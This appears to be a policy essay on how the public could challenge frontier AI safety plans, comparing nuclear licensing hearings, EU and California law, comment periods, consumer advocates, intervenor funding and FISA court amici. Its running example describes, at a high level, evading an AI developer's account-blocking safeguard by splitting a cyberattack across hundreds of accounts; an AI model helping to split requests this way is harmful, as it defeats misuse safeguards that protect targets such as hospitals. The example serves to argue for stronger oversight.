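In a hypothetical case, a network engineer at a hospital in Fresno, California, reads that a developer is about to release a model with advanced hacking skills. The developer's plan allows the release because the company blocks any account that asks for help with an attack. The engineer thinks criminals could split an attack among hundreds of accounts, each making a harmless-looking request. The hospital's petition might meet the NRC's six requirements for a contention as follows.

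| What the petition must contain | The hospital's petition |
|---|---|
| A specific issue | The safeguards would not stop an attack divided among many accounts |
| A brief basis | The company's published tests cover one account at a time |
| Scope | The case is about whether the safeguards are adequate for this model |
| Materiality | The plan allows release only if the safeguards work |
| Supporting facts or expert opinion | A security researcher's report describes how such an attack succeeded against an earlier model |
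| A genuine dispute | The petition cites the page on account blocking and explains the gap |

#### A US nuclear-style hearing

Suppose Congress had required approval for the model's release and copied the NRC's procedure. The hospital's contention would probably be admitted, since the hospital would not yet have to prove that the attack would work. Standing would be harder to show, because the developer would argue that criminals might never use the model, or might attack one of the country's thousands of other hospitals.

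The law could presume standing for anyone who runs a type of system that the developer's plan identifies as a likely target. The parties could then argue about probability at the hearing, as in Calvert Cliffs, and the hospital would not need the company's private test results to establish standing.

Under the presumption, a developer could reduce the number of challengers by describing the risks vaguely, so a regulator should be able to add to the list of targets. If the hospital lost, it would still have to meet the ordinary standing test before a federal court would hear its appeal.

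#### The European Union

If the hospital were in Lyon and a national authority had to approve the plan under a law like the EIA Directive, the hospital could comment as a member of the public concerned. It could then go to court in a country that requires only a sufficient interest. In Germany, it would have to identify a legal right of its own, although a recognised group would not.

But the European Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and the rules for challenging an EU institution are much stricter. Someone who challenges a decision addressed to another party usually has to show that it concerns them directly and individually. Since *Plaumann*, a 1963 case brought by a German clementine importer, the Court of Justice has read "individually" to mean that something must set the claimant apart from everyone else. In 2021 it used this test to reject a case brought by families who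 thought the EU's climate targets were too weak, even though drought and heat had badly affected some of them. A hospital in Lyon that uses the same software as a thousand others would almost certainly fail the test too.

EU law already contains a possible solution. Since 2023, a group of at least 4,000 people has been able to ask an EU institution to reconsider an act that may breach environmental law, if its members come from five or more member states, with at least 250 from each. A similar rule for AI would let people act on a shared danger without having to claim that it was unique to them, but it would achieve nothing at present because the AI Office does not approve safety plans.

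#### California

Unlike the imagined licence, California's law already exists, but the hospital could contest almost nothing under it. The engineer could report the weakness to the emergency office, but the office could ignore the report. Public-interest standing would not help, because the office has no duty to assess the plan.

If the hospital had bought the developer's service in reliance on the plan, it could sue the developer for misleading it. It would lose if the plan had described the safeguard honestly, however weak the safeguard was. Only the attorney general could seek penalties under SB 53.

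### Objections to wider standing

Giving everyone the right to challenge a safety plan could produce too many cases. In reactor licensing, the contention test keeps the number of cases small even though many people have standing. But the test works partly because a good petition takes weeks to prepare, and AI can now draft a plausible one in minutes, so a regulator might receive thousands. It could group similar objections into a single case and choose one party to argue each case. This would limit the regulator's workload, but most petitioners would have little say in how their objections were presented.

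Rivals could misuse the right too. The Save the Plastic Bag Coalition, a group of companies that made and distributed plastic bags, sued Manhattan Beach, a city of about 34,000 people, over its ban on shops giving out plastic bags. The coalition argued that the city should first have fully studied the environmental effects of paper bags. Three years after the ban, the California Supreme Court accepted that the coalition could bring a public-interest case despite its commercial motive, but ruled that the city had not needed the study.

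An AI developer could use the same tactic to delay a competitor's model. Excluding rivals altogether would be a mistake, because another developer may be the only outsider with the computers and staff to find a serious flaw. The regulator could accept a rival's evidence without making the rival a party, and require every petitioner to disclose who paid for its case. A rival could still give its evidence to a friendly group, but disclosure would at least let the judges take that into account.

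The speed of releases is a stronger objection. Even the NRC's fastest track takes 147 days, which is longer than the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. A hearing on each model would either delay each release for months or end after the model had become obsolete.

It would make more sense to contest the plan, which is supposed to govern several models, because a weakness like the one the Fresno hospital found would also matter for the next model. The annual review that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require would be a natural time to do this. Releases could continue during the case unless the petitioner showed a strong chance of severe and irreversible harm. This compromise would fail if the developer could rewrite the disputed rule during the hearing, so the law would also have to require notice before a company weakened its plan.

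Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. The Fresno petition relies on published tests, but the company might reply that its unpublished tests covered many accounts and that releasing their details would teach criminals how to avoid detection. A judge could examine the results in private and let a security-cleared advocate argue the hospital's side. The hospital would then rely on a lawyer who could not tell it what the evidence was, and its engineer, who understood the weakness best, might never learn why the judge had rejected the hospital's objection.

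## Open comment periods

A comment period avoids most arguments about standing because anyone can write in. If a US agency proposed a rule on AI safeguards, the hospital engineer in Fresno could object to it without showing that criminals were likely to attack her hospital. The agency would have to consider her objection and might have to answer it, but she could not question anyone or demand documents.

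### Notice and comment

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a federal agency making a rule to publish a notice in the Federal Register with the proposed rule or a description of the issues. The agency must then let "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments. After considering them, it publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Section 553 sets no minimum time for comments, whereas the EU's EIA Directive guarantees 30 days.

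The Act does not require agencies to reply to comments. Courts added that duty, as Levin explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025). Judges in the 1960s and 1970s reasoned that an agency that left important objections unanswered had not made a rational decision. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further and described the reply as part of the procedure itself, writing that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". Lower courts also require agencies to disclose the scientific data behind a proposal so that people can criticise it.

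A comment usually counts as significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require the agency to change the rule. Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long document. Courts can disagree about whether a comment meets this test. When two federal appeals courts considered the same conservation group's comment on a tax rule, one held that the Treasury had answered it too briefly, while the other held that the comment needed no answer.

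A court can block a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. In 2022 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a single plan to cut ozone-forming pollution in 23 states. It chose the pollution controls by estimating what would be cost-effective if all 23 states took part. Commenters warned that the estimate might change if some states dropped out, and courts soon removed 12 states from the plan. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), five US Supreme Court justices suspended the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it, because the EPA had given no reasoned response to the warning. The four dissenters thought the commenters had barely raised the point and that the EPA's failure to respond probably made no difference to the plan.

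The APA does not require agencies to take comments on general policy statements or on their own procedural rules, which probably explains how the NRC could turn its mandatory hearing into a public meeting without taking comments first. The Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, so the government might not have to take comments on its security reviews of AI models even if it made those reviews compulsory. And because the Act applies only to federal agencies, it does not require an AI developer to take comments when revising its own safety plan.

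### Requests for information

An agency that has not yet proposed a rule can issue a request for information, which asks the public for facts and opinions. Submitting comments online looks much the same as it does for a proposed rule, but the APA's duty to respond does not apply, so officials can read the comments without explaining how they considered them.

The White House invited public comment on its AI Action Plan in 2025. It asked in a Federal Register (2025) notice which policies would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and avoid unnecessary burdens on companies. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, counted 10,068 relevant responses received in the five weeks to 15 March.

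More than 9,000 responses came from individuals and about 755 from organisations, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the same responses. They counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", a broad category that includes private individuals, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo. They discarded the other 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

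Nearly all the individuals who responded objected to AI companies' use of copyrighted work. The Action Plan, published in July 2025, does not mention copyright. It also omits the privacy law and the limits on high-risk uses that many organisations had requested. It includes some of their other popular requests, such as AI education and a better electricity grid, but the administration may have wanted those anyway. Since nobody had to give reasons for accepting or rejecting any request, it is impossible to tell how much the 10,068 responses mattered.

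### Consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three governments' consultations on AI. They chose countries that had published the comments submitted, and asked how each government publicised its consultation, what background material it provided, who replied and whether officials used the replies.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
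|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | A draft roadmap for ethical AI | Models whose weights anyone can download |
| Time open | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 were public | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36%) | Academia (57.5%) | Individuals (74%) |
| What the government published afterwards | A response linking concerns to planned actions | A final roadmap that identified no changes | A report that did not explain how comments had affected it |

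Far less than 1% of each country's population took part in its consultation. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation began and did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The American notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Australia made the most effort, adding several round tables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants.

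Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments had informed and consulted people and acknowledged their views, but that none had been responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary expert group after submissions called for specialised oversight. The low turnout matters if officials want to know what the public thinks, because that requires a cross-section of people, but a single knowledgeable reader may be enough to find a mistake. The NRC received only 33 submissions on its proposed rule on contested hearings and still dropped two of the changes that most worried potential intervenors.

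In March 2025, a government-backed expert group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and received over 60 submissions. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The final version summarises the criticisms and explains how the group dealt with them, although the group had no legal duty to do so.

### A thousand participants in the EU code

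The EU's Code of Practice was a bigger test because it would help determine what AI developers put in their safety plans. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting, which was open only to eligible participants who had signed up by 25 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online*. Attendees included developers, campaign groups, academics and businesses that build on other companies' models.

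The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the first draft using responses to an earlier public consultation. Under the Commission's announced procedure, participants could then comment in meetings or send written comments within two weeks.

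The chairs received 354 written submissions on that draft. They also polled participants live, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Polls are a practical way to hear from hundreds of people in one meeting, but the chairs chose the questions, so anyone with an objection the chairs hadn't anticipated still had to submit it in writing and hope they would take it up.

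Developers of general-purpose models had separate workshops with the chairs, and the Commission promised to share the minutes with all participants. According to Euronews (2025), two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, still concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. In the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published shortly before the code was finished, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

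Talking to the developers separately made sense because they would have to carry out the tests and knew which ones were feasible. But a campaign group that read the minutes afterwards could correct a misleading claim only after the chairs had heard it. The AI Act also gave participants no right to a reasoned answer to each objection, and no court reviewed the chairs' choices.

### Draft safety plans and industry standards

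No AI developer appears to have held a formal comment period on a draft of its safety plan. Outsiders usually see a plan only once it is finished.

The public has a slightly better chance to influence industry standards, which companies may later cite in their plans. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's (ANSI) *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write a standard for managing the risks of the most advanced models. ANSI accredits the committee in charge, and ANSI's general rules require public review of a draft standard and a written reply to objections, which is more than any AI developer has promised for its plan.

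Joining the work earlier is more demanding, since a volunteer may have to attend technical meetings for months, while a company can send an employee. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is promoting the project. A standard also covers general methods, so a hospital could suggest that developers test for attacks split among many accounts, but it could not get a ruling on whether a particular company had run such tests.

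### Repeat players

Frequent commenters learn what agencies want. Levin cites research showing that officials pay most attention to industry and other experienced participants, and that well-funded groups can overwhelm an agency with technical material. Later studies of US rule-making found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, although earlier studies did not.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI. After excluding short comments, duplicates and attachments, they counted the sources cited in each of the 2,664 substantive comments that remained. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from individual businesses.

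This counts against the idea that AI companies dominate comment periods by overwhelming officials with research. The companies may still have influence, because they can also lobby officials privately, and a regulator may trust a developer's unsupported statement about its own model. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may also leave detailed argument to them.

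Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments for being too short to contain much substance, and individuals had written about four-fifths of them. An agency that gives most weight to data and technical recommendations will probably discount such comments too, which puts ordinary people at a disadvantage. Even a good comment may change little. An analysis of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments accompanied no change to the binding text.

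### Fake and automated comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million. An investigation by New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments using real people's names without their consent. One college student who opposed repeal used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names.

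The commission repealed the rules, but the fake comments may have had little to do with it, because agencies don't count comments as votes and can answer an argument once however many copies they receive. The deception still harmed the people whose names the campaign used, and it made genuine opinion much harder to measure.

AI makes copied comments easier to disguise. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the 1,810 that the government received. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. People who read a sample could not reliably tell them from human comments, even though the model wrote far worse than current ones do.

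AI-generated comments could also create a legal problem that the net neutrality comments did not. A modern model can produce thousands of different objections, each citing a page and some evidence, and any of them might count as significant. An agency would have to find the few that mattered, knowing from *Ohio v. EPA* that a court might suspend the rule if it missed one. A company could cheaply use this tactic to try to delay a safety rule.

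### Repairs

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that agencies could use AI to group similar comments and flag duplicates. His example is an EPA standard for fine particles in the air. The EPA had to process 700,000 comments, and changing the standard, a single number, took three years and a 200-page explanation.

Research on AI consultations gives some idea of how well software could read and sort public comments. Carvão and colleagues compared two language models on a sample of the Action Plan responses. The models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of organisation behind a response, but only about 85% of the time on its general outlook. Tran and colleagues' software missed between 10% and 19% of the citations that human readers had marked in a test set. Researchers can tolerate this much error, but a court could strike down an agency's rule because the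 agency missed one comment. Officials would need to check the groups by hand, and commenters should be able to see how the software had grouped their comment and object if it was wrong.

AI may also help people write better comments. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built that lets people search AI laws and bills, ask questions about them and draft changes. They tested part of it on 24 people who knew little about two AI bills. When asked what they would change, most participants raised practical questions that would be useful to a regulator, such as what a bill covered and who would enforce it. But participants rarely opened the cited passages to check the tool's answers, so a mistake by the AI could easily end up in a comment. The test also did not establish whether the tool helps people write better comments than they would alone.

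A structured form would help with both problems. It could ask commenters to identify the disputed passage, explain what is wrong, attach any evidence and propose a change. This resembles an NRC contention, but commenters could leave a box empty without losing the right to comment. Agencies could also confirm email addresses to prevent the use of stolen names. They should not require everyone to publish their identity, because an employee of an AI company who knows about a weakness might fear losing her job. In the American consultation on model weights, 81 of the 241 individuals chose to remain anonymous.

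Aaronson and Moreno focus on who hears about a consultation. They recommend wider advertising, plainly written background material and regular online town halls. These measures would probably make the responses more representative, but they would do less to uncover technical mistakes.

### A comment period for a safety plan

A legislature could add a comment period to the annual review that SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require. It could also require a shorter comment period whenever a company wants to weaken its plan between reviews. One possible timetable is below.

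| Step | Annual review | Proposal to weaken the plan between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment on the draft | 45 days | 21 days |
| Developer publishes its answers | 30 days | 14 days |
| A public office decides whether the answers are adequate | 20 days | 10 days |
| Total | 95 days | 45 days |

The developer would publish the draft plan with every change marked, its reasons for the changes, and summaries of the test results that support the plan's thresholds and safeguards. Without the results, commenters could judge only whether the plan sounded sensible. The developer could withhold dangerous details from the public but would have to give them to the office.

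The developer should answer first because it knows the model best, but if nobody checked its answers, it could dismiss a serious objection in a sentence. The duty to respond works under the APA because a court can set the rule aside. For frontier AI, the law could keep the old plan in force until the office, which in New York might be the new AI office, had found the answers adequate and given reasons. That finding would also be an official decision, which current AI laws lack, so someone with standing could ask a court to review it.

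Safety improvements should take effect immediately, with comments afterwards. US agencies sometimes do this with urgent rules, although some courts have doubted that officials keep an open mind about a rule they have already issued. This concern matters less when the change makes people safer. The office would need the power to reject a company's claim that a change is an improvement, since a revision might add one safeguard while raising the threshold at which another applies.

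Developers would sometimes release models faster than the 95-day timetable allowed the process to finish. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra less than 95 days after GPT-5.6. Releases would therefore continue under the existing plan, and each model's published test results would have a permanent page for comments. Most comments could wait for the next annual review. If one identified a specific failure in a safeguard already in use, the office could require an answer within ten days.

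The Fresno engineer could use that page to report that the company's tests covered only one account at a time. The company would have to cite a test that covered many accounts, improve the safeguard or explain why the gap did not matter. She would probably get an answer while the model was still in use, which no current law guarantees.

### What a hearing adds

If the company replied that its unpublished tests had covered many accounts, the engineer would have to take its word or rely on the office to check. An intervenor in an NRC case could get the relevant documents and suggest questions for the judges to put to the company's witnesses. A commenter can do neither, so the procedure works best for catching mistakes visible in the published material.

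A hearing also has a more independent judge than a comment period does. When an agency proposes a rule, it answers objections to its own work, and a court then reviews only whether the answer was reasonable. Under the timetable above, the office would judge a company's plan instead of its own, but it would still decide only whether the company had answered adequately. A commenter with standing can often challenge an agency's rule in court, but the Supreme Court held in *NRC v. Texas* that commenting on a proposed nuclear licence does not make someone a party who can appeal.

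The dispute over cracking concrete at the Seabrook nuclear plant shows how much being a party can matter. If C-10 had only been able to comment, the NRC's staff could have responded by reasonably explaining why they accepted the owner's tests. Because C-10 was a party, a licensing board had to examine the evidence itself, and it added conditions that the staff had not required.

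## Public advocates and funded intervenors

C-10 got its extra conditions at Seabrook only because it had found an expert and the money for a long case. When a danger is spread over many people, each of whom stands to lose little, nobody may have enough reason to pay for such a case. Suppose a better safeguard on an AI model would spare each of five million people an expected loss of $2 a year. The safeguard would be worth a total of $10 million a year to them, and a legal case to obtain it might cost $500,000. But anyone who paid for the case would get back only $2 a year, and everyone else would benefit for free. The developer would bear the whole cost of the safeguard, so it would have good reason to hire lawyers to oppose it.

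Some governments appoint a public advocate, an office or lawyer whose job is to represent the public's interest before a regulator or court. Others pay private groups to take part in proceedings.

### Utility consumer advocates

US states faced this problem when they regulated electricity prices. A state commission decides what a monopoly utility may charge, usually after a trial-like hearing called a rate case. Customers "could not realistically participate" in such complex proceedings, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*. In the 25 years from 1970, 31 states created consumer advocates to participate on customers' behalf (Holburn and Vanden Bergh 2006). These offices are independent of the commission and have the legal authority and money to represent customers before regulators and courts.

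Public advocates get their money from the state budget, a fee on utility bills or, for non-profit advocates, sources such as donations and membership dues. The governor, the legislature or the attorney general may appoint the head of the office, depending on the state. Seven states have more than one advocate and five have none, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy.

In *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) compared rate reviews of US electric utilities between 1980 and 2007 in states with and without a consumer advocate, controlling for other differences between the states. Commissions in states with advocates allowed utilities a return on shareholders' money that was 0.45 percentage points lower on average. Fremeth and colleagues estimated that this reduced an average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or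 3.7%. If that utility had 500,000 customers, each would save about $16. That is too little for one customer to justify hiring a lawyer, but the combined savings would be far more than a lawyer costs.

The study also found fewer rate reviews in states with advocates, perhaps because utilities delayed requesting increases they expected advocates to oppose. Households in those states paid less relative to other customers, so part of their savings may have come at the expense of businesses rather than the utility.

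States did not create advocates at random, which makes it harder to separate cause and effect. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn) found that Democratic state governments were more likely to create one when they were less sure of re-election, apparently to protect consumers from whoever governed next. Those states might have become tougher on utilities anyway. Still, the evidence on advocates is better than the evidence on most forms of public participation, and it suggests that a permanent, funded opponent can change a regulator's decisions.

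The result is less certain to carry over to safety. Advocates can point to the saving from a lower price but may never know whether a better safeguard prevented anything. Their work has also spread well beyond rate cases. Advocates surveyed by Katz and Schneider (2023) described working groups, task forces and legislative hearings as essential to their effectiveness. An AI advocate with a small staff could similarly spend most of its time in meetings.

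### Paying outsiders to take part

California has a public advocate for utility customers, but private groups that take part in utility cases can also recover their costs. Under the state's intervenor compensation programme, a group can claim reasonable costs if it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision and would otherwise have suffered financial hardship. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers within a year, under California's *Public Utilities Code § 1807*.

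Intervenors can claim large sums. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists a January claim for $3.09 million from The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group. In a case about the cost of keeping the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant open, the Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, a critic of the plant, claimed $381,665 and Californians for Green Nuclear Power, a supporter, claimed $52,273. The programme can therefore pay for opposing views of the public interest in the same case.

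Groups have to finance the work themselves and then wait to be reimbursed. The California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code* gives the California Public Utilities Commission 75 days to decide a claim, or 50 days after an audit report if that is later. In July 2026 the commission still listed a claim for $403,164 that the Green Power Institute had filed 564 days earlier. A large organisation can survive such a delay, but a few neighbours who have to pay a hydrologist probably can't.

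A substantial contribution is also hard to define. AT&T's planned takeover of T-Mobile's US business collapsed while the commission was investigating it, so the commission never ruled on the merits. A state appeals court held in 2016 that intervenors could still qualify for payment if they had contributed to an interim order. But the court later threw out the resulting award, as Justia's *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018) records, because contributing to such an order did not by itself justify paying for all of a group's work. An AI regulator would often face this problem, since a developer might fix a weakness or withdraw a model before anyone ruled on it.

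The California State Auditor (2013) found administrative weaknesses in the programme but concluded that the commission had generally followed the law in making awards. The Environmental Defense Fund reviewed such programmes and judged them cost-effective, but accepted that they are sometimes unsuitable. The group is not neutral, because it has intervened in utility cases, including the Nine Mile Point 2 case.

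#### Canada pays in advance

Canada's nuclear regulator gives people money before they do the work. An independent committee reviews the applications and recommends how much each applicant should get. In December 2025, for example, the committee considered Sagkeeng Anicinabe First Nation's request for funding to review a report on the regulator's oversight of nuclear laboratory sites, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2025) awarded up to C$18,645. The commission's *Participant Funding Program decision* on BWXT, a fuel manufacturer, concerned a fund of up to C$75,000 for everyone who wanted to review the company's performance halfway through its ten-year licences.

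The regulator also funds its critics. According to its *Grants and Contributions*, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission funded the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a long-standing opponent of the industry, to intervene over a waste facility's licence. The federal Impact Assessment Act requires a similar fund for reviews of large projects such as mines and pipelines.

These grants would pay an expert to read a safety report and write a critique, but not to build a rival model of an accident. Recipients also have a weaker role than American intervenors. They normally make a submission and answer the commissioners' questions, but do not cross-examine the company. Canada's nuclear regulator does hear people with useful expertise as well as people with a personal interest, and a similar rule for AI would solve a research institute's problem of getting standing. The grants show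 that a regulator can pay for criticism of the plants it licenses, but not how often that criticism changed a licence.

### Why the NRC pays nobody

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered funding intervenors in the 1970s. In February 1976 the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, the GAO, advised that the NRC could already do so. GAO's later opinion *B-92288* quotes a passage from that advice that let the NRC reimburse people who could not afford to take part if it thought their participation was necessary to represent opposing views adequately. Elsewhere in the advice was a stricter test, under which the NRC could pay only if it could not reach its decision without the intervenor.

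The NRC adopted the stricter test and then said it could not imagine a case that would meet it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings* (1977). It doubted that funded intervenors would contribute much more than unfunded ones, because its own staff already examined applications thoroughly. It also expected funding to cause delays and cost perhaps several million dollars. The commissioners made one exception and asked Congress for $200,000 to fund participants in a rule-making on plutonium fuel, where the questions were new and unusually broad.

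Commissioner Victor Gilinsky dissented. He had seen intervenors prompt the agency to act and challenge staff positions that would otherwise have gone untested. Cohen's figures partly support the majority, since even well-funded intervenors lost most of their disputes over safety. But the Carolina group at Catawba had evidence it could not present because it had no lawyer, a problem that funding would have solved.

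Starting in fiscal year 1981, Congress used the law that funds the NRC to forbid it to "pay the expenses of, or otherwise compensate" intervenors, as GAO's *B-208637.2* (1988) explains. A court held in 1987 that the ban did not cover the cost of lawsuits, so Congress extended it to intervenors' court appeals. In 1992 Congress applied the ban to future budgets as well.

The Union of Concerned Scientists commented on an NRC rule about changes to existing reactors, then sued and won $60,513 in legal costs. The NRC argued that the ban prevented it from paying because the group was an intervenor. GAO disagreed because commenting on a rule does not make anyone a party. Under the ban, a group could therefore recover its costs after defeating a rule in court, but not after defeating a reactor licence by intervening in the licensing proceeding.

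Senator Edward Markey introduced the *NRC Office of Public Engagement and Participation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would create an office inside the agency to help the public take part. An office that explains the procedure would help the Tennessee resident, but she would still need someone to pay her hydrologist.

### Arguing from secret evidence

Funding would not help a challenger who is not allowed to see the evidence. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has faced this problem because it approves spying operations in secret and normally hears only from the government. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the court had let the National Security Agency collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress responded in 2015 by requiring the court to appoint an outside adviser, known as an amicus curiae, in any case with a new or significant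 legal question, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate.

The presiding judges choose the pool of advisers, who must be eligible for security clearance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* names six lawyers and four technologists. Judges now use the advisers far more often than they did before Snowden's disclosures. The first three rows below come from Patel and Koreh (2022), in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, and the last from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

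| Period | Appointments |
|---|---|
| The 35 years before Snowden's disclosures | 2 |
| The next two years | 6 |
| About five years after the 2015 law | 17, in 13 cases |
| 2024 | 7, of five people |

The court received 352 applications in 2024, not counting its reviews of whole surveillance programmes, so the government still has no opponent in most cases. Many of those applications concern one suspect and resemble an ordinary search warrant, which a judge also grants without hearing the other side. But judges have also declined an adviser's help on important questions. In the first case after the 2015 law, Judge Dennis Saylor accepted that the legal issue was new or significant but decided he needed no adviser because only one answer was reasonable. The defence lawyer John Cline resigned from the pool of advisers in 2017 after more than two years without a case.

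Patel and Koreh found that the courts mostly rejected the advisers' arguments and imposed changes, most of them modest, only when there was overwhelming evidence that the government had broken the rules. The advisers did make judges answer civil liberties arguments in writing, and the public could later read some of those answers. The study covers only declassified decisions, and the government had released the advisers' briefs in just six of the 13 cases, so the advisers' influence may have been greater or smaller than it appears.

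#### Limits on the advisers

The court controls what an adviser sees. When it appointed the lawyer Amy Jeffress in December 2020, it listed the documents it considered relevant to her work, and the U.S. government's *Notice Concerning the Court's Order of December 14, 2020, Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020) dealt with her access to them. An adviser who relies on the court to identify relevant documents might not know what to ask for.

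A 2024 law made it the default for the court to appoint advisers when it reviews the rules for Section 702, a programme that collects foreigners' communications from American companies. But the law confined advisers to the issues the court identifies, according to the Brennan Center's *Vote “YES” on Amendment to Improve FISA Court Oversight*, a campaign document. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, has disclosed that the court set two questions for the advisers and the government to argue in a case later that year. Limiting the issues keeps a case short, but outsiders are often most useful when they notice something the judge has missed.

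An adviser who loses cannot appeal. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment that would have let advisers ask a higher court for review and given them the same access to court documents as the government, but it did not become law. *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court* (2024) also argues for more appeals, on the ground that a second hearing protects people's rights.

Outsiders may not learn how a case ended, either. By late September 2026, the government was almost two weeks past a legal deadline for declassifying one of the surveillance court's opinions (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). A month later, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the government of hiding the opinion because it criticised the government's conduct.

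#### Protective orders in nuclear cases

An NRC intervenor with access to sensitive documents has more freedom than these advisers. Under a protective order, the intervenor's own lawyer and expert can read the documents if they promise to keep them confidential. The intervenor still chooses its arguments and can appeal. NRC hearing notices have long let people request some sensitive documents before they file a petition, usually within ten days of the notice. The agency's staff check whether the person is likely to have standing and needs the information. Anyone who wants to see details of a plant's security must also pass a background check.

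The system has limits when the subject is terrorism. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, asked the NRC for a closed hearing on the effects of an attack on used fuel at Diablo Canyon. The NRC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011.

For frontier AI, protective orders would suit commercial secrets, such as how a company detects suspicious accounts. Only cleared advisers would see the few documents whose leak could help someone build a weapon.

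### What an AI advocate would need

Existing proposals for AI mostly concern people who have already suffered harm. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended that the UK government explore an AI ombudsman to support people affected by AI. An ombudsman investigates individual complaints, such as one from a person whom an algorithm wrongly refused a loan. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights demand documents about high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, but this power does not extend to frontier AI safety plans. Under the state laws described above, an attorney general can sue over a broken promise, but no one, including the attorney general, has the job of challenging a weak plan before something goes wrong.

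An advocate for that purpose could be a small office, separate from the regulator that judges the plans. It would need four powers.

The advocate should have access to the unredacted plan and the test results. SB 53 already requires developers to keep the unredacted plan for five years, so the law would only have to let the advocate read it. The advocate, not the company or the regulator, should decide which test results are relevant. Otherwise the advocate would have the same difficulty as an adviser who sees only the documents on a judge's list.

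A public advocate's office would need access to the model and staff who can test it, because lawyers alone could not tell whether a test had drawn out the model's full abilities. Twenty staff at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $8 million a year. Computing and outside experts would add $4 million, for a total of $12 million. Divided equally among six developers, that is $2 million each, or 0.4% of revenue for a company just large enough to fall under SB 53's main duties. New York already plans to charge large developers for its AI office.

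The regulator should have to rule on each objection the advocate formally raises, as a licensing board rules on a contention, and give reasons for its ruling. The advocate could also read the thousands of comments a consultation might attract, many written by AI, and adopt the best. This would protect the regulator from a flood of objections without shutting out someone who had found a real flaw.

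**A right of appeal** for the advocate would be easier to create under state law than federal law. An advocate created by Congress would have to meet Article III's test for standing, and a federal court might refuse to settle a dispute between two parts of the same government. Congress could reduce these problems by also giving a right of appeal to parties with a concrete stake, such as hospitals, and letting the advocate represent them.

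With these powers, an advocate could read any unpublished tests that the developer cited in reply to the Fresno engineer. The advocate might find that the tests used 20 accounts, although the engineer was worried about hundreds.

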